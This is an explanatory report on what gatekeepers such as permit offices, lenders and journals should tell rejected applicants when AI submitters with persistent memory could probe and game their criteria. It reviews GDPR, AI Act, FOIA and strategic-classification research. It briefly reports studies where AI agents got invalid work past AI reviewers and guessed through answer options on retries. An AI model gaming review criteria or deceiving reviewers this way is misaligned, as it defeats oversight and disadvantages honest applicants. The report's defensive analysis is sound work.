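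The Court required less. It held that the company must explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied (the judgment is on BAILII, a free legal database). The company need not disclose the full algorithm, and handing over a complex formula would not meet its duty to explain. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

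That last kind of explanation is probably the most useful to an honest applicant, and it also leaks the most. A person told that she would have passed with €200 more income a month has learned the threshold. But the Court offered this only as one way to comply, so a gatekeeper worried about leakage can look for another.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court accepted that trade secrets can limit what an applicant sees, but the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much to disclose. A national law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake is incompatible with the GDPR. The judgment does not discuss withholding information because the applicant might use it to game the next decision. A lender could perhaps present that worry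 as part of its trade secret. That would be harder for a public office, since its criteria usually have no commercial value.

This right covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It therefore does not apply to an office where three human reviewers vote on each plan, as long as they really make the decision. It could apply if software began rejecting homeowners' plans without human involvement. A property company could not claim the right on its own behalf, because the GDPR protects the data of natural persons.

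Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions in which people rely on an AI system's output. A person affected by such a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be one of the high-risk kinds listed in Annex III, which include systems for hiring and credit scoring. The annex does not name building permits or journal manuscripts.

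*Article 86*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the provision's start date as August 2, 2026, the general start date of the act. In July 2026 an amending regulation called the AI Omnibus postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that it did not change the general date. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, also concludes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates, and Article 86 appears to be one of them.

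However, the amended *Article 113* also postpones the section of the act that classifies systems as high-risk. An institution could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. An applicant could reply that the Annex III list already exists and that the legislature would have postponed Article 86 by name if it had meant to. The applicant's reading seems slightly better, but a cautious gatekeeper would prepare explanations now and not rely on either reading.

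### Legal grounds for secrecy

US tax law gives the clearest permission to keep a gate's workings secret. Under section 6103(b)(2) of the Internal Revenue Code, no law requires the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to disclose its standards for selecting tax returns for audit, or the data used to set them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. The IRS acknowledges that it scores returns with a formula, the Discriminant Function System, which estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax due, but it keeps the formula secret.

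The permission lets the IRS keep secret only how it chooses whom to check. Taxpayers can still read the rules on what they owe, and when the IRS demands more tax, section 7522 of the same code requires it to describe the basis for the demand. The permit office could likewise publish its drainage standard and give reasons for each rejection, while keeping secret how it chooses which sites to visit. It would need a basis for that secrecy in its own state's law, because the tax provision protects only tax audits.

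A more general ground for withholding is exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on public access to government records. It lets agencies withhold law enforcement records that would reveal investigative techniques, or guidelines whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people circumvent the law. A plan for catching forged engineering certificates might qualify. A scoring guide for routine applications is much less likely to, because it is hard to call ordinary review law enforcement. For years agencies used a different exemption, meant for internal personnel rules, to withhold manuals that might help people evade the law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* in 2011.

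The same act also bars a federal agency from relying on a staff manual or instruction against a member of the public unless the agency has made the document available or the person has actual notice of it. An agency that rejected applications under an unpublished checklist could therefore lose in court even if nobody had asked for the checklist. City and state offices come under state public-records laws, many of which have similar exemptions, worded differently.

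Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other hosting services to give users specific reasons when they remove or restrict content. Article 17(2) exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and the act's preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as typical means of spreading it. The developer's 40 permit applications a month are commercial and arguably high-volume, but they are not deceptive, so the permit office would still owe the developer reasons if it were a platform. The exception also requires a platform to judge that content is deceptive before withholding its reasons, and a user it misjudges may never learn why their content was removed or restricted.

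### The FDA's rejection letters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recently chosen to publish more of its complete response letters. It sends a company one of these letters when it declines to approve a drug, describing the deficiencies it found. Until 2025 most of the letters were not public. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 for products it had since approved. In September it published 89 more, for applications that were pending or withdrawn, and announced that it would publish future letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publication.

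The FDA gave two main grounds in its July announcement. Companies repeat one another's mistakes because they cannot see what the agency objected to in earlier applications, and they give the public an incomplete account of their own rejections. The FDA cited a 2015 analysis by its researchers, which found that companies announcing a rejection left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had asked for a new clinical trial, companies left out the request about 40% of the time.

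Publishing rejection letters lets every submitter learn from every rejection. A drug company files too rarely to learn much from its own outcomes, so an AI system that prepares drug applications would learn far more from the published letters. The risk of gaming may still be fairly low when reviewers ask for something expensive and real, such as a missing clinical trial, because a company can't supply one by rewriting its application. But it might use the letters to learn how to present a weak trial, and reviewers would have to watch for that.

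### Who holds the right when an AI system files

Each of these laws gives rights to the person or company it designates, not to the software that prepares an application. For an AI submitter, the rights holder will usually be its operator or the operator's client.

| Duty | Who is owed the reasons | How the reasons may be sent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The credit applicant, or the primary one if there are several | Usually in writing, to the last known address or through a third party |
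| Section 555(e) | The person whose written request the agency denied | With the notice of denial |
| CMS-0057-F | The doctor, hospital or other provider that asked for approval | By portal, fax, email, mail or phone, and through the API from 2027 |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The person whose data the automated decision used | In a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form |
| AI Act Article 86 | The person affected by the decision | The article prescribes no channel |
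| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The user who supplied the restricted content | To the user's electronic contact details, if the platform has them |

In most of these cases, a gatekeeper could lawfully send its reasons to a human and give the AI system only the verdict. Under Regulation B, a lender has notified an applicant once it delivers or mails the notice to her last known address, regardless of who filled in the form. Section 555 entitles a party to appear through a lawyer or another qualified representative. It leaves open whether nonlawyers may represent others, and it does not mention software. The permit office could therefore ask each operator to name a human contact and send the reasons to that person, unless state or local law requires another method.

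The health insurers will lose this option once the API duty applies, because they must then send their reasons in a form that software can read. The GDPR also limits it, since a letter that an applicant could read only at the office's counter would hardly be "easily accessible", and the regulation calls for electronic answers to electronic requests where possible.

Sending the reasons to a human contact would not keep them out of the AI system's memory for long, since she could photograph the letter and upload it. The office would have to forbid her to share it with the system, and the laws above neither provide for such a condition nor clearly rule it out. A public office that imposed one without specific authority would be in a weak legal position. The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of an explanation is to let the person contest the decision, and a ban on using software to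 prepare the challenge would work against that purpose. Legislatures have rarely restricted what people may do with official decisions, although France bans the profiling of individual judges.

The laws also do little to limit how often one operator can collect reasons. Each rejection creates a new right to an explanation, so the developer could receive up to 40 a month. The GDPR lets an institution refuse or charge for requests that are clearly excessive, in particular because they are repetitive, but Regulation B and section 555(e) have no comparable limit for someone who files many genuine applications.

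### Private gates

A gate's disclosure duties depend more on its industry than on whether it is private. Lenders and health insurers are mostly private companies but have some of the strictest duties. Scientific journals generally have no such duties. A journal can reject a manuscript in one sentence, and the author can claim a fuller answer only under the journal's own policies or a contract with it. Conferences that post their reviews online do so by choice.

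The same is true of open-source projects. Scott Shambaugh told the AI agent why he was closing its request to matplotlib, but he could have closed it without explaining. He could also have written a policy of not giving AI agents explanations. Even if such a policy is legal, it may not slow an AI submitter down.

In the EU, an app store that removes an app normally has to give the developer reasons under the Digital Services Act. The duty applies less clearly when the store refuses an app before listing it, because Article 17 covers restrictions on content that users have already provided. Private foundations that award research grants are in much the same position as journals. A private gate that lets software reject people on its own could still owe them an explanation under the GDPR if the decision affects them significantly enough. It is unclear whether rejecting a manuscript or a small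 grant application would meet that test.

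## Deciding what to tell a rejected submitter

Where the law leaves a choice, a gatekeeper can answer a failed application in five main ways: say nothing, give only the verdict, name the broad category of the problem, name the faulty part without giving the value that would pass, or give full reasons. It can also choose when to reply and to whom. A fuller reply helps an honest applicant fix her plan, but it also helps an AI submitter with persistent memory predict the next decision.

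The permit office's eight undisclosed thresholds give a rough measure of how much each reply reveals. As in the earlier calculation, the AI submitter starts from an application that passed, reviewers make no mistakes, and each threshold takes ten yes-or-no answers to find.

| Reply | Submissions needed to find all eight thresholds | What an honest applicant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 or more | Whether the office has decided |
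| Bare verdict | 80 | Which part failed |
| Broad category | 40 | Which of four criteria failed |
| Faulty part | 10 | How far short it fell |
| Full reasons, with required values | 1 | How best to meet the requirement |

The figure for broad categories assumes that the office sorts the criteria into two groups of four and says which groups contain a failure. The submitter can then test one criterion from each group at a time, which halves the search.

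Not replying to rejected applicants hides very little from an AI submitter, because the office still has to tell successful applicants that they may build. Once the usual waiting time has passed, the AI can infer that it was rejected. Silence costs it some time, but also leaves a homeowner unable to tell whether the office rejected her plan, lost it or hasn't opened it. Telling applicants they were rejected, without giving reasons, protects the review almost as well as silence and treats the homeowner better.

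### Bare verdicts

Bare verdicts are still hard on honest applicants. Suppose a homeowner's plan fails one of the eight criteria and she doesn't know which. If she corrects one at a time and refiles, she will need four or five attempts on average. The developer's AI system files enough applications in six days to test all eight.

Bare verdicts also do not reliably stop a submitter that is trying to deceive. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to get invalid work past a panel of AI reviewers. Within five attempts, the panel wrongly passed work in 40.5% of 79 cases when the agents received detailed feedback and in 20.3% when they received only a bare rejection. The detailed feedback combined the decision, the reasons and a history of earlier attempts, so, as Huang and colleagues point out, the experiment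 did not isolate the effect of explanations. A real submitter can keep its own history even if the gatekeeper gives only verdicts, so bare verdicts might protect a real gate less well than the 20.3% suggests.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) measured how much agents gain from a simple notice of failure. The benchmark has 97 long tasks in computational biology, divided into 662 graded steps. In one mode, an agent answers each step once. In the other, an agent whose answer scores below 0.7 out of 1 is told that it fell short and can try again, up to three attempts in total. The retries raised the 12 models' average scores by 0.09 to 0.13, and the best average rose from 0.57 to 0.67.

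Shaked and Nagisetty treat these gains as an upper bound on how much feedback helps agents correct their work, because an agent can also use a failure notice to search for an answer that passes. They also counted each agent's best attempt, so extra tries would have raised the scores somewhat even if the agents had learned nothing.

Agents hunted most obviously on steps with a fixed list of possible answers, where they tended to guess their way through the options. Shaked and Nagisetty therefore left 177 such steps out of their analysis of retries. On the remaining steps, the share that passed rose from 15–24% at the first attempt, depending on the model, to 22–34% within three. Permit forms also contain closed questions. If a field allows four answers, an applicant who guesses blindly but never repeats a guess has a 75% chance of finding the right one in three tries, even if the office never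 explains a rejection.

Secrecy can also lead the gatekeeper to make more wrong decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models a gatekeeper that keeps revising its rule and applicants who know only the past versions. If applicants respond to a weighted average of those versions, the worst-case number of wrong decisions can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, represents their memory of old rules. At γ = 0.9, the factor is ten. This is a worst case, but it suggests that a gatekeeper that hides a new rule may keep receiving applications written for the old one.

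### Broad categories and named faults

Naming only the broad category of a fault gives an honest applicant somewhere to start, but it can also mislead her. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that people who respond to a partial explanation can end up worse off than if they had done nothing. A homeowner whose letter says only "drainage" might spend $8,000 on a larger drain when the fault was an unsigned calculation. Vague replies also strike people as unfair. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which social media users thought moderation less fair when the platform pointed them to general guidelines, and trusted the platform more when it explained the decision.

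*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* proposes recommending a specific action instead. The office might tell the homeowner that a drain of 512 liters a second would pass, without saying whether a smaller one would. The office can reveal less by rounding its recommendations up to multiples of 128 liters a second. On a range that runs to 1,024, the AI submitter then learns which eighth contains the threshold and still needs seven verdicts to find it exactly. The homeowner gets a plan that will pass, though she may pay for a slightly larger drain than she needs.

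Another compromise, which Shaked and Nagisetty suggest for future benchmarks, is feedback that identifies the faulty step without showing what a passing answer looks like. For example, the permit office could write that the drain is too small without giving the required size.

A classroom experiment shows how sparse feedback could hurt honest applicants. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, divided 46 students into three groups. The first group learned only which tests their programs had failed, the second also saw the output each test expected, and the third received hints as well. On the first assignment, the first group averaged 70 points out of 100 and the second averaged 95. By the third assignment, the gap had shrunk to about four points. Adding hints to the expected output made no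 significant difference.

The students who got the least feedback resubmitted most often. Hao and colleagues think these students weren't getting the help they needed, although teachers and researchers have often interpreted frequent resubmission as gaming. Likewise, a permit office that only names faults could receive more refilings from honest applicants and mistake them for probing.

Better wording may recover part of the loss. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) randomly assigned wrong submissions from 215 students to receive plain-language hints, AI-generated examples of failing test cases, or no AI feedback. The hints were associated with higher completion rates and faster correct solutions. The test cases had mixed effects, which depended heavily on whether the cases were valid. A sentence about what to work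 on can therefore help a submitter more than a technical detail, especially if the office isn't sure the detail is right.

### The case for full reasons

The main objection to all of these restrictions is that reading the reasons for a rejection helps honest submitters improve and exposes reviewers' mistakes.

There is decent evidence for the first part. In a study of introductory programming at five US colleges, *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025), submissions that students made after checking their feedback tended to score higher than those they made after ignoring it. Diligent students probably check more, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomized experiment on 31,020 research manuscripts, in which tailored AI feedback raised the share of authors who revised within a month by 12.55%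 relative to a control group. The effect was larger for authors with less access to established feedback networks. The experiment counted revisions and does not show that the papers got better, but it suggests that withholding feedback most hurts submitters who have little access to it elsewhere. That could include the homeowner, who may have only the rejection letter, whereas the developer can hire an engineer to explain it.

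Evidence from social media is harder to interpret. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier work in which users who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to break the rules again. Zhou and colleagues caution that researchers don't know whether users who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the rule or learned to get around it. Their own study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit has the same problem, because it counts users as compliant if they stop attracting moderators' attention without sharply reducing their posting, which would include users who have learned to avoid detection.

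The objection is stronger when it concerns reviewers' mistakes. If the panel is wrong about 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, the office makes about 100 wrong decisions a month. An applicant who is told that her plan lacks a fire lane can point to the one on page six, but she can't do that if she is told only that the plan was rejected. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that authors' replies to reviewers do change scores in scientific publishing, mostly where the authors can clarify or correct a specific concern.

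A gatekeeper may also have its own reasons to say little. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that institutions can use the fear of gaming to hide bias or careless work, and that nobody should accept at face value the claim that disclosure would enable gaming. They would require institutions that use algorithms to publish their rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, overall and for particular groups of applicants. The permit office could do the same for its human reviewers. These figures would contain almost nothing an AI submitter could use to game the review, but they would not help the homeowner with the fire lane.

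The office can also check its reviewers' reasons internally. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that an AI system commented on 18,946 reviews at the ICLR conference in 2025, and that reviewers revised 5,031 of them, or about 27%. The system took no part in the acceptance decisions. Such a check may catch a vague or careless review, but the applicant is more likely to notice that a reviewer misread the plan.

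### Delayed and batched replies

A gatekeeper that wants to keep its letters informative can send them less often. By the earlier calculation, replying only at the end of the month would double the length of the AI submitter's search if letters gave only a verdict, and more than double it if they named faults. Delay helps little if letters state the required values, because the submitter needs only one. Honest applicants would wait about 15 days longer on average for each reply.

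Leinonen, Denny and Whalley (2022), in *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects*, compared two years of one course. In 2019, students could hand in a project early and receive automated feedback on two fixed dates. In 2020, they received it immediately, but only during the last five days and with a penalty for repeated submissions. Average marks were almost the same, at 86.8% in 2019 and 88.7% in 2020. In a survey, 87.5% of respondents said they had received helpful feedback in 2019, against 71.7% in 2020, though the penalties and the pandemic may account for some of that difference.

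Fixed dates seem to work badly for people who miss them. Among the 2019 students who had failed the first half of the course, those who met one of the early dates averaged roughly 70% on the project, compared with 40.2% for those who submitted only at the end. Students who start early probably differ in other ways, so the missed feedback may explain only part of the gap. Still, a permit office that batches its replies should publish the dates well ahead, because first-time applicants are the most likely to miss them.

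### Reasons for a human representative only

Another answer to the objection is to send the full reasons to a human and only the verdict to the AI system. Cofone and Strandburg discuss several arrangements of this type, in which an institution can disclose details to an independent auditor, an expert agency or, in a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers under a court order. They also suggest disclosure to trusted representatives such as unions and public interest groups.

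Mistakes can still be corrected if the reasons for a rejection go to a person and not to the AI system. An engineer who represents the developer reads that the drainage calculation used the wrong rainfall table, sees that the reviewer misread the calculation, and appeals. She can do this without telling the AI system anything, so it learns only that the verdict changed.

Sending the reasons only to the engineer does much less for improvement, because whoever writes the next draft needs to know what was wrong with the last one. If the AI system writes the draft, she may never show it the letter, but telling it to enlarge the drain to 512 liters a second still passes on the reason. To prevent this, she would have to make the corrections herself and keep the corrected plan out of the system's memory. An operator that pays for an AI system to save her that work is unlikely to agree.

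More often, the human will paste the letter into the system. *AI for Auto-Research* describes tools that already break reviewers' comments into separate concerns, draft replies and track revisions. An employee whose job is to get permits has good reason to use one. Suppose the office rejects 20 of the developer's 40 applications in a month, and each letter has a 10% chance of ending up in the system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the letters state required values, the system may need only one.

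Courts have begun to restrict what people may put into AI tools, but for a different purpose. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Colorado barred both sides from entering confidential material into an AI tool unless the tool's provider had agreed by contract not to train on the material, to limit its disclosure to others and to delete it on request. The plaintiff had apparently already put confidential material into an AI system, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026). In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas court banned the use of public AI tools on anything the parties exchange before trial. The court expected the parties to hand over more documents because of the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*.

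A permit office with similar protection might write franker letters. But both orders allow closed systems that keep the material private, and an operator's own AI submitter could be such a system. It could retain every letter without violating either order. The permit office also lacks a court's power to punish violations.

The choice of representative therefore matters more than the confidentiality rule. Cofone and Strandburg warn that intermediaries have their own interests, and suggest watching who funds auditors and perhaps giving group representatives a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent. Such a duty would help a homeowners' association, whose members mainly want to know whether the office treated them fairly, but it would work against the office if the representative owed it to the developer. An independent engineer who handles appeals and has no part in preparing applications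 would be a safer choice. The AI system would still receive verdicts, though, and could learn from them.

### Choosing a reply

The office can choose a reply for each criterion separately, starting with how easily a submitter can fake it. Cofone and Strandburg list four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously increases gaming:

1. The criterion is an imperfect stand-in for what the institution cares about.
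2. The disclosure concerns something that submitters can change to improve their chances.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. The change improves the measurement without improving what it stands for.

If an inspector measures every drain before the building opens, drain capacity doesn't meet the last condition, so the office can tell everyone, including AI systems, what capacity is required. But a traffic report could meet all four conditions if reviewers judge it mainly by its wording.

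If a criterion is easy to fake, the office should next consider how often the submitter files while the threshold stays the same. A homeowner who learns the threshold can misuse it once. A small builder files 24 applications a year, which is too few to find the threshold from broad categories, since that takes 40 submissions, but more than enough to find it from named faults, which takes ten. The developer files 480, so even bare verdicts would delay its AI system by only two months, and the office will need other defenses too. If the office can identify applications that draw on one shared memory, it should count them together.

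The office should accept more inconvenience to honest applicants when the stakes are higher. A badly placed parking space does little harm, while a blocked fire route could kill someone.

| Criterion | Submitter files rarely | Submitter files often |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to fake | Full reasons | Full reasons |
| Easy to fake, low stakes | Full reasons | Faulty part |
| Easy to fake, high stakes | Faulty part and a rounded recommendation | Broad category or bare verdict, with full reasons to an independent representative |

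Any legal duty to give reasons sets a minimum for the reply in every cell. The office can also begin with the shorter reply and release more if an applicant shows that the decision looks wrong, a version of what Cofone and Strandburg call phased disclosure. The homeowner with the fire lane on page six would then get her explanation. An AI system could request a fuller explanation after every rejection, so the office should require evidence of a specific mistake before providing one.

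## Deciding which criteria to keep undisclosed

A gatekeeper, such as a permit office, has to decide which of its criteria to publish before anyone applies. Keeping a criterion secret makes it harder for applicants to fake, but also harder for them to meet. The office therefore needs to know which criteria applicants could game if it published them, and whether secrecy would protect those criteria for long.

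### When publication allows gaming

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) contains a shorter version of the four conditions above. Its test has three parts: how closely a criterion tracks what the institution really wants to know, how easily applicants can change their result on it, and whether such changes lead to wrong decisions.

The office can publish the required width of a fire lane, for example. It wants fire engines to reach the building, and the lane's width closely tracks whether they can. A developer who learns the required width and widens the lane to meet it also makes room for the engines.

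Now suppose the office treats a site as risky if it has flooded in the past 30 years. This is only a rough measure of the real risk, since a site may have stayed dry by luck. But applicants can't change which sites flooded. An applicant who reads the criterion and builds elsewhere has done what the office wanted, so the office can publish this criterion too.

Suppose, finally, that reviewers favor traffic reports that list many measures against congestion. The length of the list is only loosely related to actual congestion, and an AI system can add to it with almost no effort, so the office will approve buildings that jam the street. Publishing this preference would invite gaming. The office could hide the preference or replace it by making the listed measures binding conditions of the permit. Cofone and Strandburg point out that institutions often have this choice between secrecy and a criterion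 that is harder to game. Secrecy is usually easier for the institution, which is a reason to distrust a decision to use it.

In their later article, Cofone and Strandburg propose a check on that temptation. If an institution's errors differ strongly between social groups, or are mostly of one type, the law should presume that the institution must disclose more unless it can show otherwise. An office that wrongly rejected far more applications than it wrongly approved would then have to justify keeping its criteria secret.

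One of their arguments is weaker against AI submitters. In 2019 they expected the complexity of machine-learned decision rules to hinder gaming, because people would struggle to work out what to change. An AI system that receives 480 decisions a year can fit a model to those decisions and test changes on the model.

### Secret checks and the size of the penalty

A gatekeeper can also publish every requirement and hide only which ones it will check. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) works out when this deters cheating. He starts with a road of Z miles and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine is K.

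If drivers don't know where the police are, the expected fine for speeding on any mile is KG/Z, since the chance of being fined is G/Z. Every mile looks the same to them, so they speed everywhere if KG/Z is less than V and nowhere if it is more. If the city announces the locations, they obey on the G watched miles, as long as K exceeds V, and speed on the rest. Secrecy is therefore better when KG/Z > V, and announcing is better when KG/Z < V < K.

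Suppose the permit office has 100 requirements and time to check ten of them on each application. Skipping a requirement saves the applicant $1,000, and the penalty is $5,000 for each violation found. If the office keeps the ten checks secret, a skipped requirement has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so the expected penalty is $500 and the applicant skips all 100. If the office announced the ten checks, the applicant would at least meet those ten requirements. With a penalty of $20,000, the expected penalty under secrecy is $2,000, and the applicant meets all 100.

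The break-even penalty is $10,000, or ten times the gain. An office that cannot raise its penalty can check more requirements per application instead. It would have to check 20 with a $5,000 penalty, while five would be enough with a $20,000 penalty.

A reviewer can also choose a policy between secrecy and full announcement. Lazear describes how the California Highway Patrol announced before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80, without saying exactly where. The permit office could likewise announce that its ten checks will all come from a list of 49 requirements. At a penalty of $5,000, the expected penalty for skipping one of those is about $1,020, just over the gain from skipping it, so the applicant meets all 49, compared with none under complete secrecy and ten under full announcement.

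A gatekeeper that judges secrecy by the number of violations it catches can end up keeping the worse policy. In the tax version of the model, secrecy brings in more money even when checks are too few to deter anyone, because everybody cheats and some get caught. At the $5,000 penalty, the permit office would collect $50,000 per application in fines while the applicant ignored every requirement. If the office announced its ten checks, it would collect nothing, but the applicant would meet those ten requirements.

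Lazear also finds that secrecy works better for people who can comply easily, while people who find compliance hard need to know what will count. He concludes that tests should be well defined for younger children and vaguer for advanced students. With a $20,000 penalty and secret checks, the developer's AI system would meet all 100 requirements at $1,000 each. A homeowner who had to pay an engineer $3,000 per requirement would do better to skip them all and risk the penalties, but she would meet the ten being checked if the office announced them. The office might therefore tell small applicants what it will check and keep this secret from large ones, if it can stop large applicants from posing as small.

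### Uncertainty about what will count

Another option is to publish the criteria but hide how much each one counts. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who needs a worker to put effort into two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, and only he knows which. If the employer pays a known rate for each task, the worker concentrates on the easier one. No menu of such pay schemes gets both kinds of worker to work on both tasks.

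In the opaque scheme, the employer commits to choosing between two pay formulas by coin toss. One pays more for the first task and the other pays more for the second, and the worker must divide his effort before the toss. If he dislikes risk, he works on both tasks so that his pay depends less on the coin. Jeremy Bentham applied the same idea to civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who could not predict what they would be asked would have to prepare every part of the subject.

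The drawback is that the worker bears a risk and wants higher pay for it. Ederer and colleagues show that for every coin-toss scheme, some transparent scheme gets the same total effort with less extra pay for risk. Opacity can therefore be better only by balancing effort between the tasks. Transparency is always better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if balance isn't valuable enough, or if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to make him work on both tasks. Opacity is better, for example, if the worker only slightly prefers one task, or if he strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure his performance accurately.

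The permit office pays no wages, so its applicants would bear the risk themselves. Whether an AI system's operator would balance its applications depends on how much it minds that risk. Suppose a coin toss for each application decides whether the office scores the drainage section or the traffic section, and each point in the chosen section is worth $1,000 to the operator. For the same spending, the AI system can earn 20 points in drainage and none in traffic, or nine in each. The lopsided application brings either $20,000 or nothing, an average of $10,000, while the balanced one always brings $9,000.

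A homeowner with one application might take the $9,000. The developer files 40 applications a month, so its luck largely evens out. Lopsided applications would leave it worse off than balanced ones in about one month in five, but in only about 1% of years. An operator would need to be very cautious to give up 10% of its average return to avoid that risk. Some are that cautious, for instance when a bank loan depends on a single large project. But an AI system told by its operator to get the best average result has no reason to accept a lower average in exchange for certainty.

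The office could restore the risk by tossing one coin for the whole month. The lopsided strategy would then bring the developer either $800,000 or nothing, compared with a guaranteed $360,000. But the office would have to hold every reply until the end of the month, because the first one could reveal which section counted.

### The price of opacity

Hiding a rule makes it harder for the gatekeeper to predict what applicants will do. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* measures the resulting loss as the "price of opacity", which is the gatekeeper's error rate when applicants have to estimate the rule minus its error rate when they know it. A positive price means secrecy causes more wrong decisions than it prevents.

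In the drainage example, the office had raised its bar to 89, the highest score an application deserving 70 could reach with polish. Suppose it now hides the bar and applicants believe it is 88. Everyone who needs polish stops polishing at 88 and fails. Because of this one-point error, the office rejects every deserving application between 70 and 88.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* proves that secrecy must increase the total number of mistakes if the share of applicants who would pass a published rule but fail the hidden one is more than twice the published rule's error rate. If the published rule gets 5% of cases wrong, at most 5% of applicants are mistaken approvals that secrecy could correct. So if secrecy turns more than 10% of applicants from approvals into rejections, more than 5% of applicants are wrongly rejected as a result, and these new mistakes outnumber the corrected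 ones.

The researchers also used data on 20,222 loans from the lending site Prosper to simulate applicants. The lender's error rate was about nine percentage points higher when applicants had seen only a few past decisions than when they were fully informed. With 4,096 examples, it was still about four points higher. Roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed with full information failed when they had seen few examples. One simulated applicant would have been approved had she left her application alone, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and failed.

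These results depend on simulated behavior and on a lender that expects applicants to know its rule. Secrecy can also reduce the lender's errors, since a wrong guess about the rule sometimes keeps an unqualified applicant from passing. Still, secrecy favors whoever has seen the most decisions. At the permit office that is the developer's AI system, while the homeowner has seen almost none.

A hidden rule causes further mistakes when it changes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, the source of the 1/(1 − γ) factor mentioned earlier, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules. The latest rule has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. Applicants respond almost entirely to the latest rule if γ is near 0, and weight all past rules almost equally if it is near 1.

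Suppose the office learns that it should have been accepting a new type of drainage report instead of the old one, and switches without announcing it. Qualified applicants will keep sending the old type and being rejected until decisions under the new rule outweigh the older ones in their average. This takes seven decisions at γ = 0.9 and 693 at γ = 0.999, or about three weeks at the permit office.

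In the model, some available rule would make no mistakes if applicants knew it, the gatekeeper learns the right answer after each decision, and it chooses its rules without randomness. A gatekeeper with only a few candidate rules can limit its mistakes by accepting any application that at least one remaining rule would accept, and dropping every rule that would have approved a bad one. The number of mistakes then grows only with the number of candidate rules.

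An AI submitter whose records include dates could notice that approvals had stopped and adapt by discarding older outcomes instead of averaging over them. An unannounced change to the criteria would then mostly hurt people who follow last year's advice.

### Publishing several possible rules

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study a compromise in which the gatekeeper publishes a set of possible rules and uses one of them. Their example is a firm that announces that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, but not both. A candidate who wants to be sure of passing has to prepare for both, which is easier for someone who already knows most of the material. The model assumes that applicants plan for the worst case, so they change their applications only if they can satisfy every rule in the set for less than approval is worth.

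Suppose the permit office scores each section of an application and requires a 70 in one of them. It tells applicants which sections might count, but not which one does. As before, approval is worth $10,000 and each point of polish costs $500. A deserving application scores 65 in every section, and an undeserving one scores 55.

| Sections that might count | Cost of reaching 70 in all of them, deserving | Cost, undeserving | Who polishes and passes |
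|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $7,500 | Both |
| 2 | $5,000 | $15,000 | Deserving only |
| 3 | $7,500 | $22,500 | Deserving only |
| 4 | $10,000 | $30,000 | Neither |

If there is only one possible rule, the undeserving applicant still gains by gaming it. With four, even the deserving applicant has nothing to gain from trying. Two rules separate them with the least effort, but the deserving applicant must still do twice as much work as under a single published rule, half of it on a section that won't count. More generally, Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, for a given rule, adding alternatives to the set never reduces the effort qualified applicants need to be sure of passing.

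They also had a computer choose the actual rule and the set together. On artificial data, the gate was correct 88.4% of the time with one rule, 94.5% with two and 99.2% with three. In another artificial test, the burden on qualified applicants first fell as the computer could use more rules, then rose moderately. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the computer could choose a different actual rule each time.

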